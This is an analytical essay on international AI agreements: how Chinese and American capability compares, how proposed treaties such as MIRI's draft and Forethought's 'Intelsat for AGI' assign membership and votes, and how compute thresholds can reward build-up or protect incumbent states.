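Chinese models are closer to American ones than the compute figures suggest. Finke puts them around seven months behind. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), writes that the leading American companies are six to nine months ahead and have about seven times China's compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

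If compute alone determined capability, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind, not six to nine, given that world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. This comparison is rough, because a country's total compute is not the size of its best training run. Chinese developers may also gain from distilling American models and from published research. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat compute as a direct measure of capability.

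The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Abecassis and colleagues describe DeepSeek's performance as below that of frontier models but comparable. If DeepSeek had been China's only developer, China would have fallen short of a 10^25 FLOP threshold by a factor of three.

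*Open-weight* models further weaken the link between training and capability. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can download and run the models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (July 2026), thought Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model and probably China's most capable model.

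By 3 December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from test scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test, and these comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading developers have not released.

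A government that has never trained a model can have one that is only months behind the frontier. It would score zero on a training-compute test, yet it might be able to use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research. How much it could do would depend on how many chips it had to run the model.

The best argument for continuing to count compute in some form is that more chips let a country run more AI researchers at once, and more AI workers in its economy or armed forces. Each chip also does more useful work as models improve. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage over China at nine to one and considers it more important than a lead of a few months. But this argument concerns all the chips a country can use, so it supports a threshold based on installed compute more than one based on the largest training run.

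## Who belongs and who votes in proposed AI agreements

Most proposals for an international AI agreement contain a threshold in FLOP that limits what developers may train. A state gains no seat or vote by passing it, and under some drafts could lose its access to AI chips. Capability affects who decides in these proposals mostly because the drafters had powerful states in mind when they wrote the list of members.

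### A cap on training, open to every state

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. The treaty would be "open for signature to all States" and would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. Any two countries could therefore bring it into force, even if neither had any AI developers to restrict. This would be much easier than bringing the test-ban treaty into force, which requires nine more of its 44 listed states to ratify it.

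The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, though the draft does not say how they would vote. They would also negotiate to create an international agency that could adjust both thresholds, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Control of the agency would then matter more than a place at the Geneva meetings, but the draft leaves the question of who controls it to the negotiations.

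The treaty text exempts nobody from the ban, but a companion proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), would prohibit development above the cap "except within MAGIC", the Multinational AGI Consortium. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe the consortium as a single, highly secure laboratory, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Every country could join and share in the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, but there would be "narrow participation in the most advanced research". The proposal has no capability test for states, only for researchers, whom the consortium would select for their expertise, after security checks, while trying to represent many countries.

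The exemption resembles the NPT's permission for five governments to keep nuclear weapons, except that a joint institution would hold it. The most valuable decision right would be control of that institution, including what it trains and who sees the results. Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC would give influence to states that would otherwise be left out of the technology race. They give no voting rule, so a small member's influence is impossible to determine.

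Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international laboratory. Their conditional AI safety treaty would require audits of every model above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause a model's development if the auditors found the risk unacceptable. They write that the parties "would need to include the US and China" for the treaty to be effective, but other states would not have to match those two to join.

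National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set and revise the threshold. A state without an institute would presumably have little say in it. Some researchers have suggested regional institutes to support such states. Even a national institute would cost far less than a frontier developer, so technical expertise is a much lower barrier than training compute.

### Chips and trade for states that keep the rules

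Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which borrows from the NPT, would classify states by their conduct. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states "which have not been determined to be compliant" with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A country would qualify as compliant by bringing its domestic rules into line with the safeguards and tracking its chips, whether or not it had trained a model.

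A state that failed the assessment could apply the rules and ask to be assessed again. A state that passed but later stopped complying could not buy new chips, which would affect it fairly soon because chips go out of date within a few years. The Antarctic research test carries no comparable penalty in practice, since no state has ever lost its vote for doing too little research.

Capability matters more among exporters. The agreement needs only the few exporters that dominate the chip supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Whatever the voting rule, they would have a great deal of power over everyone else because they could withhold chips.

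Belfield expects the agreement to draw some of the same criticism as the NPT, that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits. But states could join the permitted group much more easily than under the NPT, because a government can pass a law at any time, while the NPT recognizes only states that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

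Alliances could still decide who writes the safeguards. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, partly because of concerns about espionage and China's objections to export controls. China could in principle get chips by complying with the safeguards, an option the export controls in force in 2024 did not allow, but it would be following standards set by an agency it did not belong to.

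*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others, also bases participation on states' conduct. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the proposal, an International Artificial Intelligence Organization would certify states that complied with its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, and companies would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, for which Trager's group suggested 10^24 FLOP.

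A country with no AI industry could pass this test, perhaps more easily than a country with a large one. If the United States and China took part, other countries would have a strong commercial reason to follow. A country that wanted to sell AI products to either of them would have to adopt the standards, even if it had no say in writing them.

### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants governments to halt the development of *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. Its draft agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims for as many members as possible. But an Executive Council would make the decisions, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it.

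The Council's proactive decisions "require consensus among members", so either country can block one. Either can also veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the training thresholds at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

This power extends to individual training runs. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. A well-equipped university in a third country could therefore need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for a training run of about a week.

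Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making power should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", and that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer states have to approve a change. The United States and China are on the Council because of their capabilities, but no clause sets a level of capability that qualifies a state for membership. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. Such a state would have to negotiate its way in, and if the consensus rule applies to new members, either the United States or China could keep it out.

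Parties outside the Council can speak at its sessions if invited, and they would not pay for the regular budget, which only Council members fund. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without formally joining, much as it does with the NPT. Taiwan would then have no vote, even though the agreement depends on tracking the chips its factories make.

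The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join its proposed agreement. The leading members would first offer these countries trade and technology, and could impose sanctions if that failed. A country with many chips would therefore get a better offer or face more pressure to join, but its chips would not entitle it to a Council seat.

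A withdrawing state would also have to help neutralise its large chip clusters within twelve months, and the others could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. The right to withdraw gives a state little protection against bad decisions if it has to give up those chips to leave.

A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the same limits on training but distributes votes differently. Every party has one vote in a general conference. The conference elects ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council, and the other five are "designated seats for permanent members of the United Nations Security Council". These five seats are based on diplomatic standing rather than AI capability. Russia would hold one, although it had no developer on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

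The permanent seats carry less power than they seem to. If everyone attends, most Council decisions need a majority of eight votes, and choosing or removing the agency's head needs a two-thirds majority of ten. The ten elected members could do either without any of the five permanent members. The five could not even block a two-thirds decision alone, which takes six votes. The United States and China would need allies for almost everything except blocking amendments to the main text, which any party can do alone.

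Setting a cap on training FLOP does not settle who should be able to change it, because the same cap can be combined with a veto for two states or with one vote for each member state.

### Founders and shareholders in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives more detail on voting, but calls its own proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". A group of governments would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members could train other models above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval. The proposal is named after Intelsat, a satellite organisation that came to allocate votes by use, but the AGI project would allocate them by equity.

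There are nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand qualify because they already share secret intelligence as the *Five Eyes*. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because the chip industry depends on them, which gives them what Forethought calls "hard power".

Forethought applies neither reason consistently, and diplomacy explains the exceptions. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it off the founders' list to make it easier for China to join later. China is the second-strongest AI power, but Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. New Zealand is a founder, although it has no frontier developer and no role in the chip supply chain comparable to Taiwan's.

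Non-founding countries, including China, can become members by buying equity and accepting the rules, as can very large companies. Membership depends mainly on payment, and excluding a willing buyer would take a special majority. A country needs more than 1 per cent of the investment to sit on the board of governors. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1 per cent of that is $10 billion. The eight founders other than the United States share 15 per cent of the equity, and if they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get too little for a board seat.

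The United States gets 52 per cent. The project reserves another 10 per cent for countries in good standing, meaning those that have kept to the training limit and not attacked members. Half of this 10 per cent is divided equally among those countries and half according to population. The last 23 per cent is sold in stages, and companies that buy some of it get a share of the profits but no votes.

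Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States can pass these alone, and all other countries together cannot pass one without it. The draft treaty lets the project change the 10^27 FLOP limit but does not list such a change among the major decisions. The United States could therefore apparently raise or lower every member's training limit by itself, which Forethought may not have intended.

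Major decisions, which include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, amending the treaty, and ruling on whether a non-member is in good standing, need two-thirds of the votes. A non-member that loses good standing also loses all AI-related trade with the members. If countries buy all the equity for sale and every share votes, the United States is 14.7 percentage points short of two-thirds. The other eight founders hold 15 points, so the nine together can narrowly pass a major decision without anyone else. If a founder with more than a third of a point dissents, the United States needs votes from outside the group.

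But if companies bought the entire 23 per cent equity share, the United States could pass every major decision alone. Company shares carry no votes, so only 77 points would count, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or about 67.5 per cent.

The reserved 10 per cent might not carry votes either. Under the draft, members receive "influence over the decisions" on top of the benefits for non-members, which suggests that a non-member's reserved equity brings only money. The table shows the possible shares of the vote.

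| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | United States | Other founders | Reserved equity | Countries that buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 23.0% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 16.7% | None | 25.6% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% | None |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 22.4% | None | None |

Mixed cases follow from the same arithmetic. If countries buy x points of the equity for sale and the reserved equity votes, the American share is

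52 / (77 + x)

The United States would hold at least two-thirds of the votes, enough to decide alone, until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 points for sale. If the reserved equity does not vote, the voting total before any sales falls from 77 points to 67, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 points to end that power. Because the sale happens in stages, the United States would have this power at the start in both cases.

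All this assumes that shares without votes are not counted, but the draft text does not specify what the two-thirds is a fraction of. It gives votes "in proportion to equity" and denies them to companies. If it means two-thirds of all equity, company shares would work like permanent abstentions. The United States would still need 14.7 more points, which could come only from the other founders' 15 and the reserved 10, so the eight other founders could block a major decision by refusing together. Forethought's summary gives the United States "52% of votes", which fits this reading but would also be true if only countries bought equity and all of it voted.

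Forethought's main proposal requires a major decision to have the support of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. Its draft treaty omits the founding-member requirement. Under that requirement, six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a decision, however little equity they owned. A Dutch or Korean negotiator should care far more about restoring this requirement than about gaining another percentage point of equity.

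The founders would also have physical means of stopping the project, in case the United States seized the data centres after the project had built AGI. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed.

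Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version, concedes in a note that the United States might not accept the switches. Each founder could instead own part of the hardware and be able to destroy only that part. This would be a weaker check, since a founder with 2 per cent of the chips could not stop the rest.

Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give other countries some control. The treaty would be interim, with permanent terms due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first. The author has become more hesitant about whether there should be an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI systems act as people intend.

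### States below the frontier, and bodies that already exist

If only states with a frontier developer could vote, most of the countries for which Abecassis and colleagues wrote their blueprint would be left out. Those countries would pool their resources mainly because they could not reach the frontier alone.

Such a partnership would complicate an agreement that assigned votes by training compute. If the certifier split the credit for a joint training run, all the partners might fall short of the threshold. If the agreement treated the partnership as a single member, the partners would share one vote and need their own rule for casting it.

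Existing groups of governments do not choose members by frontier capability either. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as Belfield listed it in 2024, included Australia, Canada, Italy and Singapore but not China. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. Its first partners included Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, none of which had a developer on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

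The Frontier Model Forum uses frontier capability as a test for membership, but its members are companies rather than states. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work together on safety. They opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

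At its launch, the Forum defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this relative threshold is so high that a company whose model only equalled the best would fail it. The founders evidently did not apply it literally to one another. A loose definition does little harm in a voluntary industry group, because companies outside it do not have to follow its rules. A state bound by a treaty would have more reason to object if voting members applied a strict test to newcomers and a lenient one to themselves.

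## How thresholds reward build-up and protect incumbents

An agreement that gives states votes for having a capability also gives them a reason to build that capability. Counting only what states had done by some past date removes that reason, but it fixes the group of voters even if other states' capabilities change. An AI agreement with a capability threshold would have one of these problems, though some rules could make either less serious.

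### Whether the members want more of it

An open threshold does the least harm when members want more of what it measures. The Antarctic parties want more research, so they can reasonably offer votes for it, even though some states responded mainly by building stations. The NPT's members did not want more nuclear tests, so a cutoff date suits that treaty.

Governments disagree about frontier training. The Group of 77 (2026), which negotiates for developing countries at the UN, wants to reduce the gap in computing capacity between countries. Members that shared this aim might not mind an open threshold, but it would reward states for training dangerous models, which other members might want fewer states to do.

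The result might disappoint even the Group of 77, which wants computing capacity for health, education and public services. A training run that a government funds to qualify for a vote may not help with any of these. Finke expects a similar problem with agreements that relax a training limit once a condition is met, because developers would try to meet the condition whatever its purpose.

A threshold for votes can also conflict with a cap on training. MIRI's draft agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. If votes under such an agreement required a run of 10^25 FLOP, no state could qualify after signing without breaking the rules. Drafters could set the threshold below the cap, perhaps at 10^23 FLOP, but then almost any government that wanted a vote could get one.

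A closed threshold prevents a rush to build only if the qualifying date has already passed when governments first hear of it. If negotiators announced in January that votes would go to states with a large enough data centre in December, a rich government might build one in time. With a past date, though, all the negotiators would know which states would qualify under each possible choice of date.

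### What a seat has to be worth

A state has a reason to build up to an open threshold if

p × V > C − B

where V is the value of the seat to that state and p is the chance that the certifier accepts its claim. C is the cost of getting from what the state would have built anyway to the threshold, and B is what the extra capability is worth for other purposes.

Suppose a government values a seat at $500 million and is certain of being accepted, so p is 1. The threshold is a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, this takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. If local companies gain $40 million from the model, the net cost is $100 million, well below the value of the seat.

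A test of installed compute is more expensive to pass. At the 2025 price of about $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, not including buildings and power. The table assumes that a state earns back three-quarters of the chips' price by renting them out.

| How the state passes | C | B | Net cost | Worth it for a $500 million seat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $40 million | $100 million | Yes |
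| Has no chips and buys 100,000 | $3 billion | $2.25 billion | $750 million | No |
| Has 70,000 chips and buys 30,000 more | $900 million | $675 million | $225 million | Yes |

The reward therefore matters most to states just below the threshold, or to any rich state if a state can qualify with one large training run on rented chips. Drafters who want to discourage build-up should be wary of this single-run test, which is also the easiest to pass with padding.

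The chance of rejection weakens the incentive to build up. Belarus, for example, built an Antarctic station and sent 15 expeditions without getting a vote. If the government in the first row thought its chance of acceptance was below one in five, it would do better not to pay for the run. A fair and predictable certifier would remove that doubt and so strengthen the incentive.

The reward would probably be too small to matter to the leading states. They would already have votes under any likely threshold, and their companies have much bigger reasons to train models. Anthropic alone spends $500 million on compute and infrastructure in about five days. A seat is also worth little if its holder has one vote among many and no veto, or if the agreement can only make recommendations.

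A threshold set by rank can lead states to spend more. Suppose two states compete for the last seat, which each values at $500 million, and either can overtake the other by spending another $100 million. The state that is behind always has a reason to spend again, because its earlier spending is lost either way and another $100 million could win the seat. Together they could spend more than the seat is worth. States can avoid the contest, as Argentina and Brazil did when they agreed to take turns on the IAEA Board.

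Weighting votes by compute would give every state a reason to keep building, including the leader. If a state with 70 of the world's 100 units of compute adds 10, its share of the votes rises from 70 to about 73 per cent. If a state with 10 units adds 10 instead, its share rises from 10 to about 18 per cent. A ceiling on any member's votes, such as Intelsat's 40 per cent, would remove the reward for the leader but not for the others.

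Any extra competition could itself be dangerous. Hatz describes a model of technology races, by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. An open threshold rewards states that are behind for catching up but does not reward the leader for slowing down, so it would tend to produce closer races.

### Founders who never face the test

Closing the threshold keeps the group of voters fixed. Incumbents can also protect their places in that group under a formally open threshold, most simply by exempting themselves from it.

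The twelve original Antarctic parties keep their votes whether or not they do any research. The Lowy Institute's *If the Antarctic Treaty System started as a special family* describes the treaty system as built on Cold War compromises and colonial-era assumptions, and the founders' permanent votes date from that period. But the exemption probably matters less than it seems to, because most founders run large research programmes and no later party has lost its vote for doing too little research.

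Regular re-qualification would require every voting state, including the founders, to show every few years that it still meets the threshold. If removing a state's seat required unanimous agreement, a state that had failed the test could keep its seat by objecting. Requiring unanimity to renew a seat would instead let a single government remove a rival, as Ukraine might well have done to Russia after the invasion. Re-qualification therefore needs a test that produces a result without a vote, or at least a vote that no single state can block.

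In an AI agreement, re-qualification could also punish restraint. Suppose a government stops its developers from training above 10^26 FLOP for three years because it thinks their safety methods are inadequate. If votes depended on recent training runs, that government would lose its vote, and the states that had kept training would decide whether anyone else should stop.

The drafters could instead measure installed chips, which a state keeps during a pause. They could also excuse any state that paused under the agreement. Both solutions need inspectors, either to count the chips or to confirm the pause. Re-qualification also makes a seat less valuable, which reduces the reward for build-up but gives powerful states less reason to sign.

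### Incumbents who judge the applicants

Under the Antarctic rules, any consultative party can block an applicant, and in 2026 the parties considered three applicants and admitted none. Incumbents can also use a technical test to remove a state they object to on other grounds, as the IAEA Board did in 1977 when it designated Egypt over South Africa.

Discretion sometimes helps outsiders. The Antarctic parties admitted Brazil and India in 1983 before either had a station, probably because keeping them out had become embarrassing. A strict numerical test might have excluded both. Incumbents probably also know the activity well, so their judgment is useful when a number would miss something important.

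An independent certifier could apply a published test and admit any state that passed, but a state could try to block the certifier's appointment. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, could no longer take new cases after December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its members. States would have at least as much reason to block appointments to a body that decides who gets a veto over AI rules. The agreement could keep officials in their posts until their successors arrived, so that blocking an appointment would not stop the body from working.

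A numerical test would leave less for the certifier to decide, but it would be easier to game. Finke points out that conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate, and that governments may see deferring to an expert panel as a loss of sovereignty. Finke is discussing the decision to relax a training limit, where a panel might judge whether AI had become safe enough. An admissions panel would have a narrower job, so governments might find it easier to accept.

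As a compromise between independent certification and a vote of the incumbents, the certifier could publish a finding that takes effect unless, say, two-thirds of the voting states reject it within 90 days. With 12 voting states, blocking the finding would take eight objections, rather than the one needed under consensus. However, one of the four most powerful members might leave the agreement if it had to share decisions with a state it considers hostile.

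### Vetoes over changing the rules

A state that can veto amendments can keep its privileges long after the other members stop accepting the reasons for them. The United States can block any redistribution of IMF votes, for example, and China alone could stop the parties to the NPT from recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state.

The veto also helps persuade powerful states to sign, and it protects them from new obligations and from losing their seats. A clause could give capable states a veto over new obligations but not over the list of voters. States might resist that, since new voters could change later decisions, but they could still block new obligations, which are the most direct threat to them.

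*Sunset clauses*, which make a rule expire on a set date unless the members renew it, would reverse the advantage of blocking. Without such a clause, the members can normally end a treaty only if all of them agree. Finke reviewed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that none contained criteria for ending the treaty entirely. A fixed date is useful because everyone can tell when it has arrived.

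Finke warns that if a limit on AI training had an expiry date, developers who expected it to lapse could spend the remaining time preparing to train larger models, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments. An agreement could reduce such preparation by applying the expiry date only to voting privileges. The training limit would stay in force, while the capable states' special votes would end after perhaps seven years unless two-thirds of all members renewed them.

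The drafters would have to specify what replaced those votes. If the fallback were one vote for each member, capable states might leave as the date approached, and could leave quickly if the notice period were short. Finke recommends four months' notice, because a state outside the agreement could build a large data centre in about that time. The agreement that set up the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) requires at least a year, according to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). A year would give the remaining members longer to bargain with a state that wanted to leave, but it would also keep that state bound for longer if a rival outside the agreement were catching up.

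Each renewal should also last for a fixed term, because a sunset clause that allows permanent renewal may give states only one chance to withhold it. The NPT's non-nuclear states have had no renewal to withhold since the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

### Chips that outsiders cannot buy

Incumbents can keep a compute threshold formally open to newcomers while controlling the chips needed to pass it. Existing export-control groups could be used this way. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) describes how the arrangement's 42 members can restrict outsiders' access to *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military applications. China is not a member.

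Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, said it would give members reliable access to the "inputs and infrastructure that determine AI competitiveness", Energy Daily reported. In Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025), the computing professor Atreyi Kankanhalli suggests that membership could protect Singapore against shortages and include it in American discussions about joint ventures. If an agreement then allocated votes by compute, a country's share would depend partly on its relations with the United States.

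The United States had security reasons for restricting chip sales, and no agreement yet allocates votes by compute, so these controls do not prove that it wants to protect a privileged position in some future agreement. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American ones despite the controls. The controls would be more effective at keeping a state below a compute threshold than at keeping it from having capable models.

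An agreement could counter this kind of protection by guaranteeing any state that accepts inspections the right to buy enough chips to reach the threshold. But the same chips could train a dangerous model, and the guarantee would encourage the build-up that a safety agreement might be trying to prevent. The guarantee would also have to cover chips, not just AI services, because a subscription to a foreign model adds nothing to a country's training compute. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, makes a similar point about development in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), arguing that access to AI without the capability to use it does not amount to inclusion.

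Importing states may not rely on such a guarantee anyway. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that U.S. partners were joining Washington's coalition while trying to become more technologically independent. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, called the country's aim "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners".

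A less demanding rule would bar a state from voting against an applicant if the state's own export controls had helped keep that applicant below the threshold. This would not send anyone more chips, but it would weaken a useful sanction, because a state denied chips for working on weapons could use the denial to argue for a seat.

### Rules drafted by the states inside

The states that write an agreement can choose a measure that favors them without naming themselves. On current estimates, the United States would benefit most from a test based on the largest training run. China would prefer a count of chips to a measure of computing power, because many of its chips are slower. Both countries could give respectable technical reasons for these preferences.

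Countries that draft the rules can also keep particular decisions for themselves. China led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), and the bank's articles give China a veto over the choice of president. The Center for Global Development noted that this gave China more control over the presidency than the United States has at the World Bank or Japan has at the Asian Development Bank.

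Founders do not always get the rules they want, though. In early March 2015, China's finance minister said the AIIB would put countries in the region first and was not yet considering founding applications from elsewhere. China soon changed its position. The Stimson Center (2015) credits collective outside pressure, which it says also affected capital contributions, the veto and the bank's standards. Because China wanted other countries to join, they had influence before they had any votes. Outsiders would have less influence over a group that needs nothing from them.

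A double majority makes it harder for insiders to rewrite the rules in their favour. Suppose an agreement has 60 members, six of which pass the threshold, and a decision needs a majority of all the members and a majority of the six. The six could no longer change the threshold alone, since they would need 25 other votes even if they all agreed. But any three of them could still block a change, so the rule protects outsiders better against new disadvantages than against existing ones.

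Seats reserved for states below the capability threshold give those states influence only if decisions require some of their votes. Suppose the capable states hold six seats on a council of ten, and the other members elect the remaining four. If a decision takes six votes, the capable states can pass it alone. If it takes seven, they need at least one elected member, and the four elected members can block it by voting together. A powerful ally may still pressure small states to vote its way.

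With *pooled seats*, several states combine their capability to pass the threshold and share the resulting vote. If the threshold is 100,000 chips, four states with 30,000 each would pass together with 120,000. No state would have to spend about $2.1 billion on another 70,000 chips to qualify alone, so pooling reduces both the reward for build-up and the advantage of large states. But if any one state left, the other three would have only 90,000 chips and lose their vote. Each partner could therefore threaten to leave unless the others voted as it wished. A one-year grace period after a departure would give the remaining partners time to find a replacement.

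### Concentration without a threshold

Defenders of a compute threshold can reply that markets have already concentrated AI development without any agreement that gives votes for training compute, so a threshold would reflect this concentration rather than cause it. Frontier models are expensive, a few companies make the best chips, and the developers with the most customers can spend the most on the next model. The first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI found that computing infrastructure, models, data and expertise were highly concentrated, a finding the Group of 77 cited at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

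The reply is right about how the present leaders got ahead, but less convincing about what would happen next, because voting states could use their position to decide who may buy chips or how large a training run may be. Markets also only partly explain the existing concentration, since export controls have affected which countries get the best chips.

Researchers could compare how fast compute grew before and after an agreement in states above and below the threshold. The three explanations imply different results.

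| Explanation | States just above the bar | States just below the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Markets and cost alone | No change that follows the agreement | No change that follows the agreement |
| The threshold rewards build-up | Little change | Faster growth until they pass, then slower |
| The threshold protects incumbents | Growth holds up or speeds up | Growth slows, especially where voting states control supplies |

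Growth rates alone would probably not settle the matter, because the second and third effects could cancel each other out. A state might spend heavily to reach the threshold while incumbents made its chips harder to get, leaving its growth about the same as before. There would also be few states to compare, perhaps three or four above the threshold and as many just below.

Governments' actions would provide more direct evidence. If many training runs ended just above the threshold, with little improvement in the models, developers were probably aiming for the vote. If incumbents approved chip sales to states far below the threshold but refused similar sales to states about to qualify, that would suggest they were protecting their seats. Records of licence decisions would be more useful here than national compute totals, but governments often keep them confidential.

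Another useful check is whether decision rights changed when the facts they were based on did. The American share of the votes in Intelsat fell as other countries used more of its capacity, so that rule mostly tracked actual use. The NPT's list of nuclear-weapon states has not changed, although four more states have acquired nuclear weapons. A compute threshold could follow either pattern, depending on how often the certifier measured compute and whether incumbents could block the result.

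### What states outside the lead object to

Developing countries have raised the objection in language close to that of a capability threshold. The Group of 77 told the Global Dialogue that AI governance could not succeed if shaped only by "those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities". The South Centre said at the same meeting that a few large economies could not decide alone how AI is governed, and that discussions would be legitimate only if Global South countries had an equal voice.

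The South Centre's demand for an equal voice is about decision rights. The Group of 77 also wants every country to take part, and calls the UN the most legitimate forum, but most of its specific requests are for training, finance and technology. It wants to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to these. A capability threshold with generous aid might meet some of the Group of 77's requests, but it would not meet the South Centre's demand.

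China has objected mostly to exclusive groups and restrictions on technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that monopolies and controls could make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Parwaz Radio, *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens*). In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

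A Chinese position paper in July 2026 went further towards a general rule, saying that "international governance should not be replaced by small-circle governance", as quoted in Henan Provincial Government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026). The ministry had used the phrase "small circles" in February about an American-led alliance on critical minerals, in Xinhua's *China slams 'small circles' rules disrupting int'l economic, trade order* (2026), so the objection was not specific to AI.

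In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), President Xi told the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also warned against creating a new historical injustice in AI and against putting one country's security above that of others. The conference's final statement, reprinted in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), called for "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries".

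Pax Silica, the obvious target, selects members more by alignment than by capability. In January 2026 Helberg said it would not apply a "purity test", because the United States would soon run out of friends if it did, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). By August the State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 governments that Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of conflicting initiatives, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition* (2026). The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It did not name China, and Reuters could not determine when Washington intended to send it or whether the wording might change first. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

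China has its own reasons for objecting, as India had with the NPT. It is the main target of American chip controls and would benefit if other countries rejected them, but its objection can still be sound. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

### China's own conduct

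WAICO's rules are consistent with China's public position. Its founding agreement is open to all states and, according to Magliveras, sets no membership criteria, although the organisation's Council must approve each application. Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and membership had reached 38 by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

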